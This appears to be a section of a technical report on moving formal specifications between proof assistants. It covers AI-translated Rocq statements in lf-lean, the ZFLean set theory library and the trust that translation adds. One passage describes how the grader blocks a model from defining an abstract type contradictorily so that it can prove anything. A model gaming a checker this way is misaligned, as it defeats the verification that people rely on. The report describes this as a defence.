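Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, translates 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean. AI models wrote nearly all of the translation and proved that it was faithful. Theorem Labs, also known as Theorem, later worked with Anthropic on the proofs for 123 software libraries.

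For each statement, a model writes a Lean version, and an existing tool imports that version back into Rocq. The model then proves in Rocq that the original and the imported version are equivalent. For data types, this means giving functions in both directions that undo each other.

Propositions need a stricter test than logical equivalence, because all true propositions are logically equivalent. With equivalence alone, 1 = 1 would count as a translation of the bound of 0.004. Theorem Labs therefore requires the parts of the two statements to match as well. The grader also prevents a model from giving a contradictory definition to something the source leaves abstract. For instance, if the source only assumes that the real numbers exist and satisfy certain axioms, a model without this check could define them as an empty type and then prove anything.

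The models translated 97 per cent of the statements by themselves. People spent about 15 hours on six difficult ones, after which the models finished the rest. The 6,000 lines of Rocq became about 25,000 lines of Lean, with 215,000 lines of equivalence proofs. Those proofs need an extra axiom because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, while Rocq doesn't do this for ordinary propositions. The project translated the statements of theorems but not their proofs, so a Lean user has to prove the theorems again.

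### Set theory inside Lean

*ZFLean* lets users work with sets within Lean's type theory. Mathlib already contains a model of ZFC, a type whose members behave like sets. ZFLean adds relations, functions and numbers built from these sets, in about 10,000 lines. A controller could then be a set of pairs, as in the earlier set-theoretic specification, but Lean would accept C(s) only with a proof that s is in the domain of C.

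Small tactics find most of these proofs. In a case study on the semantics of a simple programming language, one command proved 26 of 30 side conditions, although most of these required lemmas added for the case study. Another tactic restates goals about ZFLean's numbers as goals about Lean's own numbers, where Mathlib's automation works. This tactic does not cover statements about arbitrary sets. ZFLean also has no real numbers yet, so it cannot handle the three-state machine's full range of values for p and q.

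ZFLean needs only Lean's three standard axioms, but its theorems are about one particular model. Restricted comprehension in that model can use any Lean predicate, including some that no formula of set theory can express. A ZFLean theorem is therefore not automatically a theorem of ZFC, and an auditor who accepts only ZFC would need a further argument.

The main directions compare as follows:

| Direction | What works | What it costs |
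|---|---|---|
| HOL Light to Rocq | automatic translation of theorems and proofs | three axioms, aligned definitions, very large proofs |
| Rocq to HOL Light | some special cases | dependent types and universes must go |
| Rocq to Lean | AI translation of statements, with equivalence proofs | an extra axiom, new proofs of the theorems |
| Set theory to Lean | sets inside Mathlib's model of ZFC | side conditions, no automatic return to ZFC |

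### Whether the first choice is reversible

If translation is this easy, the initial choice of foundation matters somewhat less, because a team could later translate only the specification and have AI write new proofs. But lf-lean's textbook statements were mostly short, and the models had much more difficulty with those that contained 17 or more new lines. Definitions of harm may well be longer than that.

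Moving towards dependent types is also easier than moving away from them. The HOL version of the three-state machine would need little change in Rocq or Lean, but it would keep `avail` as a set and `policy avail π` as a separate hypothesis, so the team would have to rewrite the specification to benefit from dependent types. In the other direction, the translator would have to turn `Action .W` into a set and add the hypothesis `policy avail π`.

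Translation can add to what people must trust. If Rocq rechecks a translated proof, a bug in Hol2dk or Lambdapi can't make Rocq accept an invalid proof, but it could change what the theorem states, so somebody has to read the Rocq statement as carefully as the original. Blanqui and Gontard's installable package also leaves out the proofs because of their size, so users must either regenerate and check them, which can take days, or trust that somebody else has done so.

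An equivalence proof like those in lf-lean can replace most of the second reading. The reader then relies on the definition of equivalence, the tools that export and import the Lean code, Rocq's proof kernel and the extra axiom. People who work with the Lean version still have to understand it, though it is about four times as long as the original. Whenever one version changes, somebody must update the other and repair the proof.

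A faithful translation also preserves mistakes. If the original HOL specification omits `policy avail π`, a correct translation will omit it too.
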